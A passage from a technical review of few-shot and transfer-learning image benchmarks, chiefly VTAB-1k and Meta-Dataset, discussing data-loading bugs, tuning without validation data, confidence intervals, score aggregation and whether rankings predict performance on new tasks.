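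Methods with similar scores can also make different predictions. Mai and colleagues found that most pairs of methods gave different answers for about 20% of the images in the texture and eye-disease tasks, and for about 35% in DMLab. A majority vote across the methods beat the weakest single method on most tasks, but this doesn't show that voting would beat the best method.

### Repeated frames and jagged pictures

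Meta-Dataset's Traffic Signs images come from videos, and the dataset stores 30 successive frames of each physical sign in order. Meta-Dataset's introductory notebook showed researchers how to load episodes but left out the instruction to shuffle the images within a class, which were not shuffled by default. The maintainers explain this in *No shuffling of examples in introduction notebook* on GitHub.

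A program that needs ten query images and eight support images of a sign might then take 18 successive frames from the same video. A model can classify those query images by matching them to nearly identical support images, so it can score well without learning what distinguishes one kind of sign from another. The maintainers call the resulting Traffic Signs scores overly optimistic. This is a problem for the benchmark because Traffic Signs is one of only two datasets it reserves entirely for testing.

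Meta-Dataset's own training program set the shuffling correctly, so the fault affected only code modelled on the notebook. The maintainers corrected the notebook and changed the conversion program to shuffle the Traffic Signs images once. These changes did not reorder data that researchers had already converted or correct code that others had already modelled on the notebook.

In one such case, a developer had rewritten Meta-Dataset's loading program for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and a user noticed that its Traffic Signs scores were too high. The discussion, in GitHub's *shuffle buffer issue*, led to a version that picks images in a truly random order. Participants also found a problem in how the two programs shrink images.

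When a program shrinks a picture, it can blend neighbouring pixels first, which is called anti-aliasing, or keep some pixels and drop the rest. Dropping pixels turns fine patterns into jagged edges and false stripes. The PyTorch function blended by default, but the one in Meta-Dataset's original TensorFlow program did not. The developer tested SimpleShot, which assigns each picture to the nearest class average, on the ImageNet episodes. Turning on anti-aliasing in the original program, with no other change, raised the score from 52.7% to 59.7%.

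The seven-point difference is larger than the 5.5-point gap between first and fifth place on the same episodes in the original Meta-Dataset study. The figures come from one developer's test of one method on one dataset, without a margin of error. The other user saw scores move the opposite way when he switched programs. Still, the test shows that two papers could use the same images, classes and method and report clearly different results because of a default in a software library.

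### Why few-shot tasks leave no images for tuning

A researcher with 1,000 labelled images can set aside 200 to choose settings, but a mycologist with one photograph of each species has none to spare. Luo and colleagues observe that few-shot studies usually tune on a large labelled validation set from the same dataset, or use defaults that earlier work had found for that dataset. They call the result the "validation set illusion", because the reported accuracy relies on labels that a real user would not have.

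Their benchmark, FewTrans, tries to remove that help. One option is to find good settings on another dataset and use them everywhere. To test whether this would work, they drew ten tasks from EuroSAT's satellite images, each with the same classes and one labelled image per class, and searched for the best settings for a small DINOv2 network on each task. The best learning rate varied 25-fold between tasks for the pre-trained weights and 20-fold for the new output layer, and the best training length ranged from 15 to 40 passes over the training images. On one task, accuracy ranged from about 20% to over 60% depending on the settings.

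Part of that variation must be noise, since the best settings for a single small task depend partly on chance. But settings averaged over several tasks also differed between datasets. The best training length was 10 passes for recognising human actions and 50 for plant diseases.

Cross-validation is the usual way to choose settings when data are scarce. It splits the labelled images into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. This is impossible with only one image per class. With five images per class and five parts, each trial trains on four images per class and tests on one, so the estimate is noisy and the chosen settings suit a 4-shot task better than the real 5-shot one. When Luo and colleagues tried cross-validation, it did worse than settings averaged over the dataset, especially with few images.

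### Averaging over the settings

FewTrans avoids choosing. Its hyperparameter ensemble works as follows:

1. Fix a grid of $N$ combinations of settings around values that worked on a separate dataset.
2. Train one copy of the pre-trained model on the support set with each combination.
3. For a query image $x$, let each copy $g_i$ give every class a score.
4. Average the scores and choose the class with the highest average.

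In symbols,

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_c S_c(x).$$

The following table gives mean accuracy over 50 EuroSAT tasks with one labelled image per class. It covers every pairing of three learning rates for the pre-trained weights with three for the output layer.

| | Output-layer setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained-weight setting 1 | 67.5% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
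| Setting 2 | 70.8% | 71.0% | 61.9% |
| Setting 3 | 45.4% | 45.6% | 42.5% |

Picking a combination at random would give 60.0% on average. The ensemble scored 70.2%, close to the best single combination, although a third of its members scored below 46%. One reason this can work is that badly trained copies tend to make scattered errors, which partly cancel, while the good copies agree.

On aircraft, however, the ensemble scored 63.4% and the best single combination 61.9%. Averaging several models often improves accuracy by itself, so the protocol does more than replace a missing validation set. Because it scores an ensemble, a method whose models make different mistakes may gain more from it than one whose models make the same ones.

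Luo and colleagues also argue that the ensemble penalises methods that are sensitive to their settings. That would be fair, since such methods are risky for someone who can't tune them. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.38 between a method's sensitivity and its loss relative to its best single combination. Sensitivity therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in that loss, so the penalty is weak at best.

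### What remains of the differences between methods

FewTrans selects its ten datasets from over 40 candidates, many of them from VTAB and Meta-Dataset. Luo and colleagues dropped datasets that had become too easy, such as Pets and Caltech101, and one with many wrong labels. They also required class names in ordinary language, so that they could test CLIP. Each dataset supplies 600 tasks, and every method gets the same ones. For methods that adapt only CLIP's image network, the averages are:

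| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 77.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.0% |
| LoRA | 81.2% |
| BitFit | 81.2% |
| SSF | 81.4% |
| Adapter | 81.4% |
| AdaptFormer (adapter beside the feed-forward block) | 81.7% |
| VPT | 82.1% |
| TSA | 82.3% |

Changing anything inside the network raised the average score by about four points over a linear probe, and the choice of what to change added at most 1.3 more. The difference between methods was larger on Fungi, where TSA, the adapters by Li and colleagues, beat full fine-tuning by 5.6 points.

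The results are worse for methods designed specifically for CLIP, most of which learn a better wording for the class names. Six of them averaged between 80.1% and 81.5%, while plain fine-tuning reached 82.7% when applied to both of CLIP's networks and 83.8% when applied only to the text network.

A harder test measures whether an adapted model can still recognise classes it had no labelled examples of, using only their names. CLIP without adaptation scored 69.3%. All six specialised methods lowered the score, to between 64.4% and 68.7%, while fine-tuning both networks raised it to 71.3%. Some of the papers introducing the six methods had reported improvements on such tests under the older protocols.

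Luo and colleagues state in one place that every method used a grid of nine hyperparameter combinations, and in another that methods with two learning rates used 27 and methods with one used 15. If the second account is right, some methods had larger committees than others, which could explain part of a small lead.

Their paired test slightly favoured LoRA over full fine-tuning, with a clear difference on only four of the ten datasets. But full fine-tuning scores 69.2% on EuroSAT in that test and 87.6% in the main results, so the conditions must have differed in a way the paper does not explain.

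The protocol still relies on a separate dataset to set the centre of each grid, though results changed little when Luo and colleagues made the grid wider or narrower. Getting the accuracy that FewTrans reports also requires training and running the whole committee of models for each new task, whereas most people would train one model and hope that its settings were good.

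## How much does the ranking depend on the sampled images, the chosen tasks and the averaging?

Even in a well-tuned comparison with correct code, different images, different tasks or a different kind of average would change the scores, and methods a point apart could swap ranks. Published margins of error usually cover only a small part of this uncertainty.

### What the interval from 600 episodes measures

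Meta-Dataset reports a method's average accuracy $\bar A$ over $T$ episodes, usually 600, with the 95% confidence interval

$$\bar A \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of accuracy between episodes. The formula assumes that the episodes are independent. But the program draws every episode from the same pool of test images, so one photograph can turn up in many of them. As Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, the interval therefore shows how much the average would vary between random sets of episodes made from the same photographs. The mycologist would rather know how much it would vary with new photographs.

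Running more episodes makes the confidence interval as narrow as one likes. On Aircraft, a linear probe on CLIP's features had a margin of 0.85 points with 600 episodes. With 60,000 episodes drawn from the same images, the margin would be about 0.09 points.

For comparison, Lafargue and colleagues sampled without replacement, so no image appeared in more than one episode. Their episodes have five classes, each with five support images and 15 query images. Each episode uses 100 images, so the 1,500 test images of Aircraft are enough for at most 15 episodes. The table gives their results for the same linear probe.

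| Dataset | Test images | Average uses of each image in 600 episodes | Accuracy, images reused | Accuracy, no reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 71 | 79.6 ± 0.5% | 84.0 ± 4.5% |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 40 | 75.8 ± 0.9% | 69.9 ± 5.6% |
| Birds | 1,770 | 34 | 96.9 ± 0.3% | 97.2 ± 1.9% |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 4.5 | 70.9 ± 0.9% | 74.8 ± 1.9% |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 1.5 | 83.0 ± 0.9% | 77.0 ± 0.9% |
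| Common objects | 151,545 | 0.4 | 72.3 ± 0.8% | 68.0 ± 0.6% |
| Quick Draw | 7,710,295 | 0.01 | 75.8 ± 0.7% | 75.5 ± 0.4% |

Across datasets and methods, the confidence intervals computed without reusing images were on average about 3.8 times as wide as the usual ones. (The paper's text inverts this ratio, but its results are clear.) On the two largest datasets they were narrower, because those datasets have enough images for more than 600 separate episodes. Lafargue and colleagues accept that the usual interval may be fair for these datasets.

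Meta-Dataset's own episodes are larger, so they reuse images even more. A textures episode with six classes, 47 support images per class and ten query images per class uses about 340 of the 840 test images, so at most two such episodes can have no images in common.

The margin of error directly affects Meta-Dataset's ranking, because methods share a rank when their accuracies don't differ significantly. If the margin on Aircraft were five or six points instead of one, many more methods would tie.

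Even the wider intervals are probably too narrow. The test split of Aircraft has only 15 classes, and each appears in about five of the 15 episodes, so the interval doesn't fully reflect how a method would do on other models of aircraft. The images in Traffic Signs are video frames, so episodes that share no images may still show the same physical signs.

### Comparing methods on the same episodes

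Some episodes are harder than others for every method. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods' accuracies on the same Traffic Signs episodes. A paired test uses this by taking the difference between two methods on each episode and then averaging the differences. If $A$ and $B$ are the two accuracies, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

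so the more the two methods rise and fall together, the less noisy the difference is.

Suppose two methods' average scores each have a margin of error of one point. If we require that their intervals don't overlap, the averages must differ by two points before we call one method better. That is stricter than necessary, because a test of the difference between two independent averages requires a gap of only 1.4 points. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.675, a paired test requires a gap of only 0.8 points.

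Lafargue and colleagues compared two networks, CLIP and DINO (the 2021 predecessor of DINOv2), each with three methods of adaptation. These six combinations form 15 pairs on each of nine datasets, or 135 comparisons. With the usual confidence intervals, 114 of them had a clear winner. The number fell to 57 when images were not reused, and rose to 94 with paired tests. At least 20 of the original 114 winners are thus unsupported by the paired test, though the paper gives 12, which does not fit its own totals. Some of the rise from 57 to 94 must come from dropping the rule that a winner's interval cannot overlap the other's, rather than from pairing itself.

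When images can't be reused, including more query images in each episode makes its accuracy less noisy but leaves enough images for fewer episodes. With five support images per class, about five query images per class worked best. On Aircraft, this would allow 30 episodes instead of 15. Across all 135 comparisons, it raised the number with a clear winner only from 94 to 97.

In one comparison, on Traffic Signs, the usual confidence intervals put fine-tuned DINO ahead of a nearest-class-average rule on CLIP's features, but the paired test without reused images put it behind. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a method can do better on one dataset and still do worse on the wider distribution it was drawn from.

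A change in the mix of classes seems a simpler explanation, since both results come from the same images. The usual procedure picks every class equally often, whereas sampling until the images run out draws more often from the large classes. In the main comparison, which covers linear probes and fine-tuning, all the Traffic Signs accuracies were six to nine points lower under the second procedure, a drop far larger than the margins of error. DINO's scores fell further than CLIP's.

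Pairing also can't correct for poor tuning. With the network held fixed, Lafargue and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat a method that needs less computation in four of 36 paired comparisons and lost in 14, but they warn that this result depends on the settings they used for fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found fine-tuning nearly four points ahead of a linear probe on CLIP's image network.

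The main obstacle to paired tests is that they need every method's accuracy on every episode, and a paper that copies another method's average from an earlier table doesn't have those figures.

### VTAB-1k's single draw of 1,000 images

VTAB avoids repeated sampling by testing each model on the whole test set of each task, but the size of that set still limits precision. A score of 75% has a margin of error of about three points on KITTI-distance, which has 711 test images, and less than half a point on a dSprites task, which has 73,728.

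VTAB-1k provides one fixed set of 1,000 labelled training images per task, and the three random seeds vary only the training run. The reported score therefore does not show how much the result would change with a different 1,000 images. The Sun397 training set has only two or three images per class, so a few unclear photographs could noticeably affect the score.

Every method trains on the same images, so the effect of a lucky or unlucky draw partly cancels out when we compare two methods, unless the draw suits one method better than the other. The 200 validation images add to this problem because each method's settings are chosen on them.

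The choice of images can matter a great deal when there are very few of them. In Luo and colleagues' one-shot EuroSAT tasks, the best settings changed sharply when only the images changed. VTAB-1k has about 100 EuroSAT images per class, so the effect should be far smaller there. Measuring it would require adapting each model to several different samples of 1,000 images.

### How far the tasks agree with one another

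Kendall's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of models, we check whether both rankings put the two in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and the share of pairs in a different order is $(1-\tau)/2$.

*The Benchmark Lottery* ranks 32 models on all 19 VTAB tasks. A ranking based only on the structured tasks has a correlation of about 0.7 with the full ranking, so about 15% of model pairs switch order. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the structured tasks make up 42% of the full score. Rankings based on a single task agree less well, with an average correlation of 0.60. Some tasks, such as judging the distance to the nearest object in a Clevr scene, have a negative correlation with the full ranking.

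A different model wins each of the three task groups, and 12 models win at least one of the 19 individual tasks. This count slightly exaggerates the disagreement, because the best models often have nearly equal scores. On Caltech101, for example, the top three scores in the original study's small search were 89.9%, 89.8% and 89.8%, so chance could easily decide which came first.

Zhai and colleagues have evidence that the ranking is more stable than this suggests. They searched every set of five tasks for those that best reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of their own models. With 1,000 labels, the best set's ranking had a correlation of 0.965 with the full one. They also chose sets without using the results of a given pair of models. The five chosen tasks then ranked that pair in the same order as the full benchmark about 96% of the time.

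But the models Zhai and colleagues compared ranged from autoencoders that did worse than no pre-training to networks trained on all of ImageNet's labels, so most pairs were easy to rank. They warn that five tasks may be less reliable for ranking similar models.

### One counting task decides a close contest

In the original study's large search over settings, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on all of ImageNet's labels averages 71.3% over the 19 tasks (the paper prints 71.2%, probably because of rounding). Adding rotation prediction raises the average only slightly, to 71.5%.

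Training on labels plus rotation prediction beats training on labels alone only because of Clevr-count, the task of counting objects, where adding rotation prediction raised accuracy from 78.8% to 96.2%. Without that task, labels alone lead by 70.8% to 70.2%. Removing any other single task would leave labels plus rotation ahead.

Both averages are reasonable. Counting is a legitimate visual task, and a gain of 17 points on it is impressive. But someone who wants to classify mushroom photographs has little reason to prefer the network with rotation, which scored lower on flowers and pets.

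We can estimate how much the choice of tasks matters by treating the 19 tasks as a random sample of possible tasks. Pre-training on labels plus rotation leads pre-training on labels alone by 0.3 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points. Pre-training on labels leads training from scratch by about 12 points, with a margin of error of 6.5. These margins are rough because Zhai and colleagues picked the tasks by hand and some tasks share images. Still, they suggest that VTAB can show that pre-training helps, but not which of two similar kinds of pre-training is better.

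### Means, groups and ranks

The way of averaging can also decide this contest, even when all 19 tasks count:

| Way of combining the tasks | Labels only | Labels plus rotation | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 19 tasks | 71.3% | 71.5% | Labels plus rotation |
| Equal weight for each of the three groups | 73.4% | 73.5% | Labels plus rotation |
| Equal weight for each of the 16 datasets | 72.5% | 72.2% | Labels only |
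| Average rank of these two methods | 1.47 | 1.53 | Labels only |
| Average rank with labels plus exemplar in the table | 2.00 | 2.16 | Labels only |

Giving each dataset equal weight halves the weight of counting, because counting is one of two Clevr tasks. Average rank favours the network trained on labels alone because it wins ten of the 19 tasks, and ranks don't reflect how far it loses on counting.

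The last two rows show how adding a third method changes the gap in rank between two others. The network trained with labels plus exemplar ranks between them on six tasks. On four of these, labels alone comes first and labels plus rotation third, so the gap grows from one place to two. On the other two, the gap grows in favour of labels plus rotation. Overall, the difference in average rank triples, although the original scores are unchanged.

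Adding enough new methods to a leaderboard can change how the existing ones are ordered by average rank, as happened with fine-tuning and prototypical networks on the Meta-Dataset leaderboard. A method's mean accuracy does not depend on which other methods are listed.

Zhai and colleagues compared several of these rules across their 18 models and concluded that mean accuracy is fairly robust. With 1,000 labels, the ranking by plain mean had a Kendall correlation of 0.969 with the ranking that weights each group equally, and 0.873 with the ranking by average rank, the lowest of the alternatives. Those figures correspond to two or three of the 153 pairs of models changing order under equal group weights, and about ten under average rank.

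This is good evidence that the rule matters little for large differences. The evidence is weaker for small differences, such as those in a table of parameter-efficient methods, where 13 methods may lie within three points of one another.

### How certain is the order at the top?

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* calculates margins of error for the 16 models on VTAB's leaderboard. Its main technique is the bootstrap, which draws test images at random from each task, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original test set. The average over the 19 tasks is then recalculated. Repeating this many times shows how much the average depends on which images are in the test sets.

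The paper also rescales each task so that the lowest score among all models and samples becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. The leaderboard's accuracies differ slightly from those in the original study.

| Pre-training | Mean accuracy | Mean rescaled score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels plus rotation | 68.0% | 88.4 | 3.8 |
| All labels plus exemplar | 67.6% | 89.5 | 3.9 |
| All labels | 66.4% | 85.1 | 5.0 |
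| 10% of labels plus exemplar | 65.3% | 83.3 | 5.5 |
| 10% of labels plus rotation | 65.1% | 83.7 | 5.4 |
| Rotation, no labels | 60.4% | 77.6 | 4.9 |

The top two models differ by 0.3 points in mean accuracy, with a bootstrap interval from −0.1 to 0.8, so their order is uncertain. Both are clearly ahead of the network trained on labels alone, by 1.6 and 1.3 points. A Bayesian model that estimates all of a network's task accuracies together leads to the same conclusions.

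These intervals may be too wide because they leave out any tendency of two models to fail on the same images, which a paired comparison would take into account. Only the accuracies were available, not a record of which images each model got right, so the intervals are based on simulated answers that match those accuracies. If two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on their difference would be about 30% smaller.

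In other respects the intervals are too narrow, because they leave out variation from pre-training and adaptation, including the draw of 1,000 labelled images, and treat the 19 tasks as fixed. In the comparison involving counting tasks, the margin of about 2.4 points from the choice of tasks is several times larger than any of these intervals.

Rescaling each task's scores from the worst model to the best reverses the order of the top two models, but the reversal depends on one weak model. With the scores from the original study's small search, rescaling puts exemplar ahead of rotation by 0.7 points. In that search, one GAN discriminator did no better than chance at locating a shape, while every other model scored at least 63.6%. Its low score widens the range for that task, which shrinks the rescaled differences between the better models. Without that discriminator, rotation leads by about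 one point after rescaling.

Ranks can hide large gaps in accuracy. The network trained on rotation without labels is sixth by mean accuracy but third by average rank, although its average rank is too close to that of the network trained on all labels to separate them. In the original small search, it scored 40 points lower than that network on pets, which put it six places lower among the 18 models. It scored only 6.7 points higher on judging the camera's height above a toy, but that put it seven places higher.

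The paper also varies the weights of the three task groups and finds that rotation without labels ranks first when structured tasks count heavily. On the original study's scores, it would overtake labels plus rotation only if the structured group had about 95% of the weight and the other two groups shared the rest equally, or 87% if all the rest went to the specialized group.

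## Do the scores predict performance on other tasks?

The mycologist doesn't need to classify pets or count computer-drawn shapes. A benchmark is useful to someone with a new task only if models that do well on it also tend to do well on tasks it doesn't contain. This property is called predictive validity.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) distinguish two inferences from a benchmark score, one about new images from the same task and one about other tasks. The first is sound if the test images are independent of the model, drawn at random from the same source and numerous enough. The second needs further assumptions, and researchers need evidence for those too. VTAB can't rely on the same conditions for tasks, because its 19 tasks are few and were picked by hand, not at random.

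### Predicting a task left out of the benchmark

Zhai and colleagues tested how well VTAB predicts performance on other tasks by comparing it with the Visual Decathlon. They fine-tuned 16 models on the tasks of both benchmarks, then held out one task at a time. For each held-out task, they ranked the models in three ways: by accuracy on that task, by results on the rest of VTAB, and by results on the rest of the Decathlon.

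The VTAB ranking had an average Kendall correlation of 0.76 with the ranking on the held-out task, compared with 0.70 for the Decathlon. VTAB therefore put about 12% of model pairs in the wrong order and the Decathlon about 15%.

VTAB had an advantage in this comparison because 15 of its tasks are absent from the Decathlon, while only six Decathlon tasks are absent from VTAB. Some VTAB tasks also share images, so when Clevr-count was held out, Clevr-distance still counted towards the VTAB ranking. However, Zhai and colleagues report that VTAB also predicted performance better on tasks found only in the Decathlon, which this advantage can't explain.

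The correlation may be lower than 0.76 for other sets of models, since *The Benchmark Lottery* found that single-task rankings of its 32 models matched the full VTAB ranking less closely.

How well the scores predict performance on a new task also depends on the size of the lead. In the original study's large search, pre-training on ImageNet labels beats training from scratch on 17 of the 19 tasks. The best model overall, pre-trained with labels plus the exemplar method, beats labels alone on only ten. On a new task, pre-training would very likely beat training from scratch, but each of the two kinds of pre-training would have a nearly even chance of beating the other.

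### Years of tuning on the same 19 tasks

Researchers tend to keep the methods that score well on VTAB, so meta-overfitting could build up over many papers even if everyone follows the rules.

Zhai and colleagues were somewhat reassured by ImageNet, where progress seemed to carry over to new data despite years of reuse. One of their sources, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), tested existing models on newly collected images. On one version of the new test set, the 13 models that originally ranked highest lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the model's five best guesses), and none moved by more than one place in the ranking. The new images came from the same 1,000 classes, though, so this result doesn't address meta-overfitting, which concerns new tasks.

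A direct test would be to run the methods published with VTAB-1k results on new tasks of the same three kinds. Comparing results across existing benchmarks gives weaker evidence. For example, adapters beat visual prompt tuning in both of the careful VTAB-1k comparisons, but prompt tuning was slightly ahead on FewTrans. The pre-trained network and the number of labels also differed between the benchmarks, so the reversal doesn't show that adapters were overfitted to VTAB.

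Some current practices make the problem more likely. *LOFT* uses a separate learning rate for each task when testing its own method, and copies some of the competing methods' scores from an earlier paper. VTAB's rules allow separate tuning for each task, but a newly tuned method has an advantage over old scores. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026), which tests replacement layers for vision transformers, reports each method's best accuracy over a range of settings. It says the usual 200 validation images were used for tuning "at first", so it is unclear which images were used to make the final choice.

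### When the order of methods changes

In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) examined whether the best meta-learner stays the best when the test tasks change. They call a test in-distribution if its tasks come from the same random process as the training tasks, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Most few-shot benchmarks are out-of-distribution in this sense, because their test classes never appear in training.

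The in-distribution test used pictures of shoes. Each task was to recognise shoes with a particular pair of attributes, and the training and test pairs came from the same list. A second version tested attributes that never appeared in training. The table compares both versions with mini-ImageNet, using five labelled images per class in all three. Ridge regression and the support vector machine (SVM) are two ways of fitting a linear classifier to the support set.

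| Meta-learner | Shoes, in-distribution | Shoes, new attributes | Mini-ImageNet, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 86.6% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Ridge regression | 85.6% | 73.5% | 77.2% |
| SVM | 85.1% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| First-order MAML | 80.1% | 68.1% | 76.0% |

The top three methods on shoes rank in reverse order on mini-ImageNet. A shift in the tasks does not always change the ranking, since new attributes lowered every score on shoes but left the order the same. On mini-ImageNet, the shift did change the ranking. Without that shift, when Setlur and colleagues tested the methods on unseen images of the training classes, the order was the same as on shoes.

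They also measured how often testing on a small number of classes ranks two models in the wrong order. They compared a prototypical network and a ridge-regression model, whose accuracies differed by 0.5 points over 120 classes, on random sets of 20 classes, the number in mini-ImageNet's test split. The worse model scored higher on 15% of these sets. In a similar comparison on tieredImageNet, using 160 test classes instead of 20 reduced the share of wrong rankings from 20% to zero in 100 draws.

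Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend larger benchmarks, including Meta-Dataset. Its ten datasets have 1,192 test classes in total, but Textures, Aircraft and VGG Flower each have even fewer than mini-ImageNet, so the advice applies less well to its individual datasets.

Validation scores can also fail to identify the best version of a model. Researchers usually save several versions during training and keep the one that does best on validation classes. On FC-100, a few-shot benchmark made from CIFAR-100, the versions chosen this way scored 0.7 to 1.2 points lower than the best saved versions across the four methods. Meta-Dataset's original study could have a similar problem, since it used only carnivores for validation.

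### From web photographs to practical images

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt fine-tuned 19 networks on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%.

Among networks with over 70% accuracy on ImageNet, ten more points of ImageNet accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.9 points on microscope images of proteins and 1.1 points on camera-trap photographs of animals. The gain was half a point or less on eye disease, skin cancer, cassava leaf disease and EuroSAT's satellite images.

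EuroSAT had become too easy, as most of the networks scored above 99% with its full training set. This doesn't explain the result for eye disease. Stronger changes to the colours and shapes of the training images raised that score by about three points on a 100-point scale, with the same network.

Fang and colleagues tested how well ImageNet accuracy, not VTAB scores, predicts performance on other datasets, but one of their results supports VTAB's general approach of averaging over several tasks. For four of the six datasets, the networks' average score on the other five predicted their ranking better than ImageNet accuracy did. This suggests that averaging can improve predictions for a new task, at least when the averaged tasks have something in common with it.

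They doubt that VTAB has the right tasks for this, because nearly all of its tasks use synthetic images or images from the web. This is somewhat exaggerated, since EuroSAT is both a VTAB task and one of their own practical datasets, and VTAB's two medical tasks and its driving task use images that were not scraped from the web.

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) trained simple classifiers on the frozen features of 46 networks for nine ecology tasks, such as identifying fungi, recognising individual beluga whales and classifying animal behaviour in drone footage. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.55 across all 46 networks and 0.42 among those with ImageNet accuracy above 75%.

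Stevens calculates from these correlations that the worse of two networks has a 22% chance of scoring higher on ImageNet, or about 30% among the stronger networks. His formula is meant for Kendall's rank correlation, but he applies it to Spearman's, which is usually higher. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the chances would be nearer 31% and 36%.

The mycologist could miss a better model for fungi by choosing on ImageNet accuracy or the BioBench average. SigLIP 2, a general model trained on captioned images, has the highest ImageNet accuracy of the leading models compared, at 88.9%, and the highest BioBench average. BioCLIP 2, which specialises in living things, reaches only 80.0% on ImageNet but scores 51.0 on the fungi task, compared with 39.0 for SigLIP 2.

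Stevens points out that VTAB has little ecological content, but he did not test whether it predicts the BioBench results better than ImageNet does. Evaluating the same 46 networks on VTAB would test this fairly directly. His results may not carry over to medicine or manufacturing, where he notes that other tasks, such as finding and outlining objects, may matter more.

### What the tasks leave out

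VTAB and Meta-Dataset contain only image classification, so even a perfect ranking on them would not show which model is best at other tasks, such as following an animal through a video. Only one of VTAB's eight structured tasks, KITTI-distance, uses images of everyday surroundings. Five others use computer-drawn scenes, and two use pictures of toys. A model that counts Clevr's simple shapes well may still be poor at counting mushrooms on a forest floor.

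Some of the natural tasks leave little room for improvement. *Visual Prompt-Agnostic Evolution* collects results in which a linear probe scores 97.0% on Flowers102 and SPT-LoRA, a PEFT method, scores 99.3%. SPT-LoRA also reaches 93.3% on Caltech101 and 91.5% on Pets, but only 55.5% on Sun397. The best networks of 2019, trained on the full training sets, had already reached 100% on counting, locating a shape and judging the angle of a toy.

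The easier natural tasks leave less room for improvement, so structured tasks have more influence on which PEFT method scores highest. The prompt-fusion method in *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* beat visual prompt tuning by 7.5 points on the structured average and by 14.7 on Clevr-count. *Rethinking Layer-Wise Information Allocation for Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) also reports a larger advantage for its method on structured tasks. These are real improvements, but a higher VTAB average may come more from gains on artificial scenes than from gains on photographs.

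### Fresh datasets and other kinds of task

*Meta-Album* (Ullah, Carrión-Ojeda and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of reuse by releasing datasets in rounds. It has 40 classification datasets in ten domains, including insects, plant diseases and vehicles. In each competition, entrants submit code and get feedback on one group of datasets, but the final ranking uses another group that they haven't seen. Afterwards the feedback datasets become public, the final datasets become the next round's feedback datasets, and new datasets are used for the next final ranking.

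Ullah and colleagues tried to avoid datasets familiar to researchers, but three of the first 30 (Flowers102, DTD and Resisc45) are also VTAB tasks. Even new datasets may contain images similar to the web images a network was pre-trained on. The 2022 competition partly dealt with this by adding a separate league for models trained from scratch.

In the 2021 competition, models faced 5-way 5-shot episodes with new classes from a known dataset. The winner combined several pre-trained networks and scored between 92% and 99% on the five final datasets. The organisers concluded that these tasks were too easy and moved to new datasets, with 2 to 20 classes per episode and 1 to 20 labelled images per class.

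In their first experiments, five simple methods ranked in a fairly stable order. Prototypical networks did best on new classes and on new datasets, although fine-tuning the last layer did slightly better on new datasets with one image per class. This is more reassuring than the reversals that Setlur and colleagues found, but the two studies compared different methods. When the episodes varied in size, accuracy correlated much more strongly with the number of classes (−0.55) than with the number of images per class (0.10).

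*Meta Omnium* (Bohdal, Tian and colleagues, 2023) changes the kind of task instead. It combines ten of Meta-Album's datasets with others for segmentation (outlining objects pixel by pixel) and for locating keypoints such as body joints. The next table shows four of the nine methods it tests, each trained on one kind of task. Meta-Curvature is a version of MAML that also learns how to adjust its training steps. Each kind of task has its own measure, so scores can be compared only within a column.

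| Method | Classification, known datasets | Classification, new datasets | Segmentation, known datasets | Segmentation, new datasets | Keypoints, known dataset | Keypoints, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 70.4 | 59.4 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Meta-Curvature | 64.8 | 61.4 | 65.6 | 49.8 | 43.5 | 16.0 |
| MAML | 58.7 | 61.6 | 54.7 | 42.1 | 25.4 | 33.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 42.3 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 25.7 | 30.0 |

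A classification score on known datasets would have been a poor predictor of some of the other scores. Meta-Curvature was the best of the nine methods at locating keypoints on cows after training on cats and dogs, but the worst at locating them on people. Prototypical networks were the most consistent, with the best average rank. Training on all three kinds of task together usually lowered scores, even though it provided more data.

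Bohdal and colleagues used a fourth kind of task, regression, only for testing. The models had to predict an angle or a position as a number, whereas VTAB divides such quantities into classes. In several cases the models did no better than always predicting the average.

Bohdal and colleagues also found that the best meta-learners clearly beat fine-tuning, the opposite of the VTAB+MD result. But the networks they fine-tuned had been trained only on the benchmark's own small datasets, whereas fine-tuning usually relies on a large pre-trained network. Starting from ImageNet weights made no consistent difference for the two meta-learners they tried it with, and they report no such test for fine-tuning.

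### Who still uses the two benchmarks?

VTAB-1k remains a standard test for parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. *Collaborative Low-Rank Adaptation for Pre-Trained Vision Transformers* (2025) uses it to compare a new method with 11 others. *Memory-Efficient Transfer Learning with Fading Side Networks via Masked Dual Path Distillation* (2026) uses it as the vision-only test of a method meant to save memory.

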